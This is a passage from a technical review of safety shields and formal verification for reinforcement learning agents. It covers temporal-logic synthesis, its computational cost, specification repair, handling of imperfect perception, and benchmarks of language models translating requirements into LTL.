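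On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with three answers to choose from. They tended to approve specifications whether or not they were correct, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, although participants preferred it. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so even a short formula can take a lot of work to check.

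How a designer structures a specification may matter more than the symbols it uses. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) compared a standard temporal logic with a hierarchical one, which divides a task into levels. Twenty people with a scientific or technical background answered 65.0% of questions correctly with the standard form and 86.3% with the hierarchical one. These figures are probably too high for users in general, because the analysis excluded respondents with low accuracy.

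Designers could also teach by example. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), people taught a robot to set a table, and a program inferred the LTL formula. Every robot set the table correctly in the tests. The most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of 21 participants on one task and for 2 of 6 on another, and several of the others were wrong by a single clause. That is impressive for people who wrote no logic, but a shield could need the missing clause to block an unsafe action, so someone would still have to read the formula.

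### A study that would settle the question

There is little direct evidence on effort. Feng and colleagues give times only for their proofs, and the oversight experiments measured hours only for simple simulated dangers. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to write an abstraction, or to have compared any two of the four views on the same machine. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares 21 methods by verification technique, types of state and action, learning rule and test environment, but not by the work they require.

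A useful study would recruit engineers with similar experience and assign them at random to the four approaches. Each engineer would receive the same machine and the same safety requirement in plain English. The researchers would record the hours spent on each row of the table, including training and debugging, and test every finished shield on cases the engineers had not seen. Without those tests, an engineer who saved time by overlooking dangers would appear the most efficient. Some participants should have help from a language model, since GPT-5 has already shortened the proof work.

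The engineers would then get a new goal, a new safety rule and finally a new machine, because a method that takes many hours the first time may take few by the fifth. If the total hours at equal safety turned out similar, the sceptic would be right that the methods mostly redistribute the work rather than reduce it. A large difference that persisted across the later tasks would show that at least one method reduces it.

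## Whether a formal requirement can become a safe policy without human help

Most of these hours would disappear if software could turn a safety rule into a safe policy by itself. It would have to write the rule as a formula, obtain a model of the environment, and compute a policy from the two. The computation is the most automated step, and programs can do it for finite models and a growing range of continuous ones. People still mostly supply the environment model. Language models can draft the formula, but they still get many complex ones wrong.

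### How long the computation can take

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph, but the graph can be enormous. To build it, an algorithm first turns the LTL formula into an automaton that can guess what will happen later. For a formula of length $n$, this automaton can need about $2^n$ states. A shield has to allow or block each action before the future is known, so the algorithm must replace the guesses with a record of every possibility still open. This can increase the number of states exponentially again, to about $2^{2^n}$. By a long-established theorem, no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time on the hardest LTL formulas.

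For example, suppose a door reads codes of $n$ bits, and at a single security check it must stay shut if the next code has appeared before. The formula compares codes bit by bit, so its length grows only modestly with $n$. But a shield that never blocks a harmless action must store which of the $2^n$ possible codes have appeared, and there are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of codes. With three bits there are 256 sets, and with six bits there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

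Most safety rules are far from this worst case. For example, the water tank's formula has several clauses and a three-second delay, but its game has only 602 states.

Designers can also restrict the language. The best-known restriction is a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has rules for the start, rules that relate one step to the next, and a condition of the form

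$$(GF\,a_1 \land \dots \land GF\,a_m) \to (GF\,g_1 \land \dots \land GF\,g_k),$$

where $F$ means "eventually", so $GF\,a$ means that $a$ becomes true again and again. If the environment keeps fulfilling its assumptions $a_i$, the agent must keep achieving its goals $g_j$. For a delivery drone, the assumption might be that the landing pad is free from time to time, and the goal that the drone keeps delivering.

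An algorithm can solve a GR(1) game in time polynomial in the number of states. This is faster because the designer has to write any memory into the specification as extra variables, so the algorithm has no guesses to remove. For the water tank, this memory would be a counter for the seconds that the valve must keep its setting. The number of states still doubles with each yes-or-no variable, so 30 variables give about a billion states.

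### When no safe policy exists

The computation can also show that no shield exists. A formula is satisfiable if some course of events fulfils it, but it is realizable only if the agent can fulfil it whatever the environment does. "The car never touches the pedestrian" is satisfiable, since the pedestrian may stay on the pavement. But if the model allows the pedestrian to step in front of the car at any moment, the rule is unrealizable for a moving car.

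This matters because a shield must have a safe action to offer in every state it can reach. A shield that only checks actions against a list of rules can reach a state where the rules forbid every action. The safety game prevents this for finite models, since every state in the winning region has an allowed action. Many robots, however, have continuous positions and speeds.

### Formulas with numbers in them

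Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend shields to formulas that compare numbers. In one of their examples, the environment chooses a whole number $x$ at each step, and the agent answers with a whole number $y$. The specification is

$$G\big(x < 10 \to X(y > 9)\big) \;\land\; G\big(x \ge 10 \to y \le x\big).$$

The requirement is realizable, because the agent can always answer 10. But there are infinitely many values of $x$ and $y$, so no algorithm can list the states of the game one by one.

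The solution is a Boolean abstraction, which replaces each comparison with a yes-or-no variable. The exact value of $x$ matters only because it determines the agent's options, and here there are three cases. If $x$ is 9, $y$ must satisfy exactly one of the two comparisons, $y > 9$ and $y \le x$. If $x$ is 8 or less, $y$ can also satisfy neither. If $x$ is 10 or more, $y$ can also satisfy both. The program writes these dependencies into an ordinary LTL formula, which is realizable exactly when the original is. A standard synthesis tool then solves the formula, and during operation a solver finds a number that fits the tool's answer.

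Suppose $x$ takes the values 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11 for $y$. The shield allows the first four proposals. At the last step, $y$ must be above 9 because the previous $x$ was 5, and at most 10 because the current $x$ is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only allowed value.

The program can save time by leaving out the case where $x$ is 8 or less. This doesn't change the answer about realizability, because a hostile environment would never choose that case when 9 leaves the agent fewer options. But the shield then treats every $x$ of 8 or less as if it were 9 and blocks some harmless actions. Keeping interference to a minimum therefore takes extra computing time.

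When the shield has to replace an action, it can search for the safe action closest to the agent's choice. A closest one always exists if actions are whole numbers, but may not if they are real numbers. For example, if a safe action must be above 9, there is no smallest safe real number, so the shield uses a safe action within a chosen tolerance.

Rodríguez and colleagues trained 500 agents to cross a grid, with noise that made the agents' positions continuous. None of the agents avoided collisions completely. They tested ten of the best over 100 episodes each. The shield cut the agents' collision rates, which had ranged from 1% to 6%, to zero. No agent succeeded less often with the shield, but the program took about three times as long to run. The specification forbade only collisions at the next step, so the experiment hardly tested the shield's ability to plan ahead. In a separate test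 on 13 specifications that combined numbers with timing, the shield took about 0.16 milliseconds to produce an output, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method.

The method works only for kinds of arithmetic in which a solver can answer the necessary questions. It also fails if a formula compares a number with an earlier one without limit. Even a rule as simple as "$y$ must always exceed the previous $x$" belongs to a class of formulas for which no algorithm is guaranteed to finish.

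### A robot that must not collide or go in circles

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this limit when the robot's present position and action determine its next position. The formula can then refer to the predicted position in advance instead of comparing the new position with the old one, and an algorithm can always decide whether the specification is realizable. This requires the dynamics relevant to safety to be known and deterministic.

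The robot has to reach a target in an unknown space without a map. It measures distances to obstacles with 23 laser beams. At each step it turns and then moves forwards or backwards. The collision rules follow from the robot's geometry. For example, it may not turn right if any beam measures less than a threshold calculated for that beam.

A shielded robot can stay safe by rocking back and forth in front of an obstacle until its time runs out, so Kim and colleagues added a rule against loops. The shield stores recent positions and actions, sorts them into cells, and forbids the robot to repeat an action from the same cell. Standing still would probably always avoid a collision in this task, but the rule can make the specification unrealizable, because a robot that has already tried every action from one cell has no permitted action left.

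Testing did not reliably reveal whether a shield could run out of safe actions. With a memory of 100 steps and the actions divided into three cells, the shield ran out in 336 of 500 episodes. With five cells it ran out in 30 episodes. With 30 cells it never ran out, but the realizability check found that it could still fail.

Kim and colleagues ran the main experiment with a setting that passed the check. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached the target, then the share with a collision. The blind agent is a trained agent without access to its laser measurements.

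| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Also choosing the closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 92% / 0% |
| Partly trained | 77% / 1% | 76% / 0% | 79% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
| Blind | 22% / 78% | 40% / 0% | 47% / 1% | 69% / 1% |

The shield made even the blind agent useful. Its remaining collisions happened because an obstacle can fit between two laser beams. The proof covers only what the sensors measure, so preventing these collisions would require more beams. In a second task, four agents had to cross paths at a safe distance, and the shield could use their exact positions. The agents came too close in 35% to 49% of episodes without the shield and in none with it.

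The check can also be too strict, since it requires a safe action even in states that a shielded robot could never reach. It determines only whether the specification is realizable, so if it isn't, a person has to think of a better one. Kim and colleagues cite the difficulty of writing requirements that are both reasonable and realizable as a key limitation.

### Filling the gaps in a partly written controller

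The expert who proved the train controller safe had to find the test for accelerating and the invariant that made the proof work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, automate both. The user of their program writes a hybrid program with blanks:

$$\text{Assumptions} \land \square_0 \to \big[\big(\,(?\square_1; \text{act}_1 \cup \dots \cup ?\square_n; \text{act}_n)\,;\ \text{Plant}\,\big)^*\big]\,\text{Safe}.$$

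The user supplies the possible actions, the differential equations, the assumptions and the safety condition. The program fills in $\square_0$, the set of states from which safety is possible, and a test $\square_i$ for each action. The tests must keep the system safe forever, and in every state in $\square_0$ at least one action must pass its test. The second condition again means that the shield must never run out of safe actions.

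The best possible $\square_0$ contains every state from which some strategy keeps the system safe, whatever the environment does. Logic can express this set exactly, but the definition contains a loop that runs forever, so a program cannot simply evaluate it. CESAR approaches the set from inside, by limiting what the fallback policy may do:

1. It finds the states from which a single action, kept up forever, is safe. Call this set $I^0$.
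2. It adds the states from which the fallback can safely reach $I^0$ by holding another action for some time before switching. This gives $I^1$, and repeating the step gives $I^2$, $I^3$ and so on.
3. It stops when the set no longer grows or when it reaches a limit set by the user.
4. It permits an action if the action is certain to keep the system inside the set until the next decision.

Every set in this sequence is safe to use, so stopping early gives the agent less freedom but doesn't make it less safe. For the train, the first step is enough. Braking forever is safe if the stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the end of the track, and the test for when the train may accelerate can be calculated from that condition. The computation therefore produces the expert's idea that the train should fall back on braking.

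The second step is necessary, for example, for a robot in an L-shaped corridor. The robot can move only left or down, always at speed $V$. It enters the upper corridor from the right and has to turn down at the junction, because the upper corridor ends in a wall just beyond it. In the lower corridor, moving down is safe forever, so this corridor is $I^0$. In the upper corridor, no single action is safe forever, but moving left and then switching to down can be safe forever.

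Whether $I^1$ includes the upper corridor depends on timing. Up to $T$ seconds can pass between decisions, so a robot moving at speed $V$ may travel a distance of $VT$ before it can turn. Suppose the junction is 2 metres wide and $T$ is one second. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot is certain to get a decision inside the junction, so $I^1$ includes the upper corridor. At 3 metres per second, it could pass through the junction without getting a decision and get stuck in the dead end. CESAR derives the condition that $VT$ must be less than the width of the junction and includes it in the solution as a formula that applies to any speed and width.

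The program can also try to show that no better solution exists. It searches outside the set for states from which the environment can force a failure. If every state outside the set is one of these, the solution is optimal.

CESAR solved all eight benchmark problems, taking between 14 and 49 seconds on each. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that the experts used, confirmed every solution. Six solutions were optimal, although Kabra and colleagues tested for optimality by hand. The other two problems, a parachute jump and a robot that moves along curves, have differential equations without a usable exact solution, so CESAR had to use safe approximations.

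These results cover much of what the expert had to do by insight, but the problems were small. To turn its logical description of the set into a usable formula, CESAR relies on quantifier elimination, which removes phrases such as "for every time $t$". In the worst case, this also takes doubly exponential time. One benchmark took 26 seconds with early simplification of the formulas and would have exceeded the 20-minute limit without it. CESAR looks only for fallbacks that eventually settle on one action, so it would miss the fallback for a car that has to keep steering around a circular track at constant speed.

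A trivial solution always exists in which no state satisfies $\square_0$ and the theorem covers no states, so the user has to check that the real starting state satisfies the computed condition. Kabra and colleagues argue that their division of labour suits engineers, who are good at listing actions and describing a machine but find it much harder to work out when each action is safe.

### Training first and verifying afterwards

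Another way to automate the computation is to train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and then try to prove it safe. When the proof fails, the designer usually learns only that the policy is unsafe. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed proof to direct further training.

Their policies are decision trees, which apply a series of tests such as "is the speed above 0.3?" and end in an action. This makes them easier to verify than neural networks. The verifier starts with a box that contains all possible starting states, splits it wherever the tree's action changes, and calculates where each piece could go next. It repeats this for up to 200 steps. As with REVEL's intervals, a verdict of "safe" is a proof, but "unsafe" can be a false alarm.

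If a box reaches an unsafe state, the program traces it back along the actions that led there. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it goes back ten steps, because at the moment of failure it is too late to recover. Half of the new training episodes then start in the traced regions, and the rest start normally. After this training, the verifier runs again.

König and colleagues compared this with the same loop without the traced regions.

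| Task | Before further training | With traced regions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: average number of steps proved safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| Mountain car: runs with a proof that the car always reaches the goal within 200 steps | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The traced regions mainly saved time. For the pole, two rounds of training with them achieved as much as ten rounds without them. But no run produced a proof for all 200 steps, and in 40 of the 48 runs with traced regions, the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward for the pole task also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. The mountain car proofs are complete, but they concern reaching a goal rather than avoiding a danger.

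The experiments also show that a policy can perform well in testing and still be unsafe. One policy for the pole task had a nearly perfect average reward, yet it failed from 12 out of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have missed these failures.

Nothing prevents the agent from failing during training, so the method can supply an initial safe policy only if training takes place in a simulator. The verifier also needs the equations of motion. König and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to shielding because it verifies the learned policy itself and needs no extra component in operation. A designer could also use the finished policy as a fallback for further learning on the real machine. The boxes from the proof, one for each time step, would then serve as the invariant set, but only for episodes no longer than the time the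 proof covers.

If a proof succeeds for only some states, the shield can cover the rest. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to navigate among obstacles and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 trials, but a verifier found inputs that led each of them to behave unsafely. A shield prevented all collisions but required 31 to 40 times as much computation, even though it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore divide the possible inputs into regions. A sampling method finds regions where the agent seems safe, and a verifier proves which of them are. The shield runs only in the regions not proved safe, which reduces computation and keeps the safety guarantee.

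### The model still comes from people

All these programs start from a model that someone has supplied: the geometry of Kim and colleagues' robot, the differential equations in CESAR, and the equations of the cart and pole. The tool from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates models, but only for environments that already exist as programs.

Software can automate one part of the modelling, the step from equations to a finite abstraction. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses a toolbox called Dionysos for this. The toolbox divides continuous states and actions into finitely many cells and calculates which cells each action could lead to. It then combines this abstraction with a temporal formula and computes a controller by solving a game, much as in shield synthesis. The engineer still has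 to know the equations and choose the settings for the division. An engineer without the equations has to learn the model from data, which gives weaker guarantees.

### Translating requirements with language models

Someone also has to write the formula. Few engineers know temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate plain-English requirements into formulas.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements, ranging from easy to very hard, from real industrial and university software specifications. They gave each requirement five times to each of six language models and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models can already perform well enough to be useful in practice without special training. This is encouraging because the requirements are real,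 but 15 are too few to estimate how often a model would make a rare mistake.

Bayat and colleagues ran a much larger and more artificial test. They randomly generated 897 different formulas, along with logically equivalent rewritings of many of them, and used a program to turn each into a stilted English sentence. Language models then paraphrased the sentences, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula. The models under test had to translate each sentence into a formula logically equivalent to the original, which a program checked. The table gives the share of correct answers when the instructions included a few examples. The last column shows the results for 42 simpler formulas from an earlier benchmark.

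| Model | Random formulas | Simpler formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47% | 69% |

Even the best model in this test got about a quarter of the simpler formulas wrong, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some of the random formulas had up to 80 symbols, with temporal operators nested nine deep, and few real safety rules are that complex. Newer models probably do better.

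Part of the difficulty is that the English can be unclear. When none of the models could translate a sentence, Bayat and colleagues checked it by hand and reworded it if necessary. They reworded 29% of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points. An engineer's requirement can be unclear in the same way, and there would be no reference formula to check it against.

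These sentences also used placeholders such as "proposition 1". In practice, a translator has to connect phrases such as "the left valve" to the right variable in the model. If it picks the wrong valve, the formula is useless to a shield even when its logic is correct. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which introduced the earlier benchmark, found that existing translation systems lacked an accurate way to make this connection.

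### Catching a wrong formula

To reduce translation errors, *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts a language model's output to valid LTL and shows the model similar translated examples. This substantially improved four small models that an organisation could run on its own computers. However, a valid formula can still mean the wrong thing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) adds a verification filter and a module that repairs faulty translations.

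In Bayat and colleagues' system, a program translates the formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user must confirm the translation as a final check before the computation starts. Fixed rules are a sensible choice, because a language model might repeat its own misunderstanding in the explanation. But people may lack the skill this check requires, since translating specifications into English did not significantly help the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment. The check may work better for short rules, such as "always, if the door is open, the motor is off", than for the long ones that language models most often get wrong.

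A realizability check catches some errors. If a mistake makes the requirements contradict each other, the computation ends without a shield and the designer knows that something is wrong. But a mistake that makes a requirement too weak easily passes the check. Suppose the rule is "if an obstacle is near, brake", or $G(\text{near} \to \text{brake})$. If the translation reverses the implication, the result is $G(\text{brake} \to \text{near})$, which forbids braking unless an obstacle is near. An agent can satisfy this by never braking, so the formula is realizable. The algorithm would return a shield that provably enforces the formula but allows the agent to drive into obstacles.

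In the accuracy figures above, this error counts the same as one that makes the shield slightly too strict. A test for shields would have to translate each English rule into a formula, build a shield from the formula, train an agent with that shield, and count how often the agent violates the rule's intended meaning. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

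## What the guarantee is worth when the model or specification is wrong

Every proof in the previous sections is about a model of the machine. If the model is wrong, the designer may have spent weeks proving a theorem that does not apply to the real machine. A sceptic might therefore prefer a hand-built controller that has passed many tests, since it takes less work. Defenders of formal methods reply that a proof reduces everything that could go wrong to a list of assumptions, which people can check and instruments can monitor.

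How good this reply is depends on what has gone wrong. The environment may do something the model excludes, the specification may leave out a danger, the sensors may give the wrong state, or the specification may be one that no policy can satisfy.

### Behaviour that the model excludes

Suppose the pressure in the water main rises, so that the water tank from the earlier example receives 3 litres a second instead of at most 2. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at level 93. If nothing flows out, the level is 96 a second later, while the abstraction allowed at most 95.

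In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, this observation moves the game to the paradise state, which counts as a win for the agent. Without such a rule, a hostile environment could win every game by doing something impossible. During operation, however, the shield allows every action that leads to a winning state, and in the paradise state all actions do, so from then on it blocks nothing. The agent may close the valve at once, which breaks the three-second rule but prevents an overflow, or it may leave the valve open, in which case the tank overflows two seconds later.

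A designer can program a better response, such as an alarm that closes the valve, but has to add it separately. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback such as braking or landing for a system that leaves the winning region. The paradise state formally belongs to that region, so reaching it would not trigger this fallback.

Losing the guarantee does not always lead to an accident. Fulton and Platzer's learned policies rarely crashed when the simulator differed from the model, but the theorem did not bound how often they could crash in that case.

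### Dangers that the specification omits

Suppose the specification for a delivery drone forbids collisions with buildings and other aircraft but does not mention people on the ground. The shortest route crosses a crowded playground, so the agent learns to fly over it at low altitude. The model is accurate and the proof is correct, but the shield does not intervene because the flight does not violate the specification. The shield might also steer the drone over the playground to avoid a building.

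This failure is harder to notice than a wrong inflow rate. A monitor can detect a wrong inflow rate because it leads to an observation that contradicts the model, but everything the drone observes is consistent with its model. People find the gap only by reading the specification and noticing it, or after an accident.

Anderson and colleagues warn that correct specifications are hard to write and that inexpert users of their system may feel "an unwarranted sense of security". The experiment by Siu and colleagues suggests that this risk is real, because their participants tended to approve faulty specifications. A proof could then do harm if the designer stops testing because of it. None of the remedies described below helps, since they all rely on the designer's list of dangers without checking it.

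### Sensors that report the wrong state

A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. For example, an aircraft may use a camera and a neural network to stay on the centreline while taxiing. If it is near the left edge and the network estimates that it is on the right, the shield allows it to steer further left.

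The shield of Carr and colleagues handles uncertainty about the state by allowing only actions that are safe in every state the agent could be in. This is too strict for many neural networks that estimate the state. If a network that estimates an aircraft's position occasionally mistakes any position for any other, the aircraft could always be anywhere, and the shield may allow no useful action.

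Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, account for the probability of each mistake. They start with a shield that assumes perfect perception. From a finite set of labelled examples, they calculate an interval for the probability of each network output in each true state. During operation, their shield tracks all the beliefs about the true state that are consistent with these intervals and the observations so far. It allows an action only if, under every such belief, the probability that the original shield would allow it is at least a chosen threshold.

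Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be at the centre or the left edge, and steering left is safe only at the centre. The network outputs "centre" with a probability between 90% and 98% if the aircraft is at the centre, and between 2% and 10% if it is at the edge. When the network outputs "centre", the probability that the aircraft is there could be as low as $0.90/(0.90+0.10) = 90\%$. If steering left requires a probability of at least 92%, the shield forbids it. A shield that used the middle of each interval would calculate 94% and allow it.

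This protection takes so much computation that the version with a guarantee was practical only for the smaller models Scarbro and Mangal tested. Another version samples only some of the possible beliefs, which takes less computation and works for larger models, but it has no such guarantee because it may miss the worst belief.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead makes the network report a set of possible states, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Calibration data, which pair observations with true states, determine the size of the set. Scarbro and Mangal object that this probability can be wrong once the agent changes its policy, as a learning agent does. If most of the calibration images come from careful taxiing near the centreline, they are a poor guide to the network's accuracy for a learner that often drives near the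 edge. Estimating the errors separately for each state avoids this problem, but if fog makes the network less accurate everywhere, the true error rates may still fall outside the intervals.

### Specifications that no policy can satisfy

If no safe policy exists, no shield can be built. This is usually the least dangerous failure, because a realizability check reveals it before the machine starts, while the designer can still relax the safety requirements.

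A designer can make an unrealizable specification realizable by assuming more about the environment. For example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must be off when methane is present, because it could ignite the gas. If high water and methane can occur together, no policy can satisfy both rules. If the designer assumes that they never do, a shield exists, but its guarantee depends on that assumption, which may be false.

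### Repairing the specification during operation

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the mine to test a shield that reacts when an assumption fails. They write the specification in GR(1), the restricted form of LTL from the previous section, and state the assumptions about the environment as formulas. For the mine, the two rules and the critical assumption are

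$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{high water} \to X\,\text{pump}), \qquad G(\text{methane} \to X\,\neg\text{pump}), \\
& G\,\neg(\text{high water} \land \text{methane}).
\end{aligned}
$$

A program compares every observation with the assumptions. When it detects a violation, it pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. It weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. In the mine, it can simply delete the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
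2. It checks whether a policy can still satisfy all the rules. If so, it computes a new shield.
3. If not, it finds a way in which the environment could force a violation, and uses this example to weaken the rules. It repeats this until a policy can satisfy them.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run only if the water is high and there is no methane. Allowing the pump to run despite the methane would also remove the contradiction. Georgescu and colleagues choose the first repair because they assume igniting the gas is the greater danger. The repair is automatic, but a person should decide in advance which rule matters more.

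The original guarantee no longer applies between the violation and the repair. Pausing the agent solves this problem in a simulator because the water stops rising too. In a real mine, the water keeps rising while the program searches for a repair, and the pump has to be either on or off. A pause is safe only if some default action stays safe for as long as the repair takes, so the designer needs another fallback policy for this period.

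Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired shield always has a permitted action in the current state. This result is weaker than it may seem because the program can keep weakening the rules until such an action exists. It tries the smallest changes first, but if those all fail, it can end with a rule that permits everything.

They trained agents in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, then tested them in one where the two did coincide. The table shows averages over ten training runs. Rewards closer to zero are better, and compliance means satisfying the repaired rules throughout an episode.

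| Controller | Reward in the new conditions | Compliant episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, shield with the original rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules, no learning | −1,018 | 100% |

The original shield enforced both rules perfectly during training. When the rules conflicted, it let the agent decide, and every test episode included a violation. The adaptive shield avoided this with little loss of reward. But the repaired rules allow the pump to stay off while methane is present, however high the water rises, so the mine could have flooded even with perfect compliance.

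In a second test, based on the game Seaquest, a submarine used oxygen twice as fast once it was down to 48 of its 64 units. It ran out of oxygen in every test episode with the original shield and in none with the adaptive shield. The agent's average reward still fell from 225 in training to 59, partly because the task had become harder.

The change also came early enough for the submarine to recover, and detecting a violation only helps if recovery is still possible. The submarine moves 4 units up or down per step and normally uses one unit of oxygen per step. If it started its dive with a full tank, it was at most 64 units deep when the rate doubled, so it needed 32 units of oxygen to surface and had 48. If the rate had doubled with 30 units of oxygen left, the original shield could have let the submarine descend to the maximum depth of 92. Surfacing from there takes 23 steps, which would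 have used 46 units of oxygen. The repair would then have had to weaken the rule against running out of oxygen.

Some assumptions cannot be refuted by observation. For example, the assumption that "the methane will eventually clear" may still prove true however long the methane has been present, so the program can only warn an engineer that the assumption looks doubtful. Searching for repairs can also become slow when the specification is large or violations are frequent.

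### Guarding against a range of probabilities

A designer can also allow for errors before they occur. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which gives the agent a limited allowance of risk, to environments whose probabilities are uncertain. Instead of one probability distribution over the next states, the shield uses a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions for each state and action. It requires

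$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \alpha(s') \le q,$$

where $q$ is the risk the agent may still incur and $\alpha(s')$ is the share of it reserved for next state $s'$. This is the earlier condition, applied to the worst distribution in the set. If the sets contain the true distributions, every policy that the shield permits stays within the risk limit.

The sets are computed from samples with Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals, a standard method. Suppose the model has 1,000 transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct. If an action has never led to an accident in 10 trials, its accident probability could still be as high as 65%. After 100 trials without an accident, the upper limit is 10%, and after 1,000 it is 1.1%. A shield that relied on the observed frequencies would treat the action as risk-free after a single trial without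 an accident.

In tests on three types of environment, the shield based on observed frequencies often broke the safety limit when it had few samples, although the agent earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit, but with few samples they reduced the reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman they could not be built until the intervals had narrowed. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield with the true probabilities. Each safety estimate used only 15 episodes, too few to detect rare failures, so the guarantee depends mainly on the theorem.

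The samples also came from a simulator, which can try every action in every state, including dangerous ones. The theorem therefore covers a real machine only if the machine's probabilities match the simulator's. Heck and colleagues similarly allow their shields to be combined with a model learned from data only if someone guarantees the model's accuracy.

Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 1%, about 1,055 trials with the same outcome are enough to rule out any other at the confidence level used above. But if a sensor fails once in 10,000 uses, the 1% minimum is wrong and the shield may miss the failure completely. Robust shielding protects against wrong probabilities, but it can still fail if the model omits a possible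 transition.

### Measuring how wrong the model is

Some agents train inside the same learned model that their shield uses to check actions. If that model represents an icy road as dry, the agent may learn to drive fast there, and the shield will allow it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that protective layers use partly independent evidence.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) gets such evidence by comparing the model's predictions with fresh runs of the real system. A neural network predicts how the state will change. The program then runs the policy in calibration runs, records each prediction's error, and uses these errors to put a margin around future predictions. With 1,000 calibration runs and an allowed miss rate of 10%, for example, the margin for one time step is the 901st smallest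 error. This works for any dynamics and any prediction model, provided the calibration runs are representative.

The next step is to calculate every state that the system could reach within these margins over $K$ steps. The program does this for $N$ starting states and counts the number $V$ from which no unsafe state is within reach. The probability that the policy stays safe for $K$ steps is then at least

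$$\left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed miss rate for a whole run and $\delta$ accounts for the limited number of starting states. Ma and colleagues used $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if every starting state passes, the result is $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 83%. A stronger guarantee needs more data. If the designer divides a miss rate of 1% equally among 50 steps, for instance, the calculation needs at least 4,999 calibration runs.

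In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, this method's policies had a high certified probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps, while none of the five methods it was compared with had a useful guarantee beyond 20. At 20 steps a second, this extends the guarantee from at most 1 second to at least 2.5. Two of the other methods also did well on safety in the drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

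This method certifies a policy but does not block actions during training, which starts with random actions. The certified policy could serve as an initial safe policy if it were trained in a simulator that matched the real machine. A learner that then changed the policy would need new calibration runs, for the reason Scarbro and Mangal give. Ma and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the state perfectly, and they call this the most important open problem.

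*Towards Safe World Models* argues that different kinds of guarantees should not share an unqualified "safety label". An 83% chance of staying safe for a few seconds, calculated from measurements, is very different from a proof that a tank can never overflow if its inflow stays below 2 litres a second.

### How much error to allow for

All these methods protect against more errors if the designer allows for more uncertainty, but they then permit fewer actions. In the water tank example, if the designer assumes a maximum inflow of $m$ litres a second, the shield forbids opening the valve above level $99 - 3m$.

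| Assumed maximum inflow (litres per second) | Highest level at which the valve may open |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93 |
| 4 | 87 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 32 | 3 |
| 33 | No safe policy |

Allowing for twice the expected inflow restricts the agent very little here and would have prevented the overflow in the first example. With an allowance of 32 litres, the agent can open the valve only when the tank is nearly empty. At 33 litres no shield exists, because a closed tank may drain to level 1, and opening the valve there could fill it to 100.

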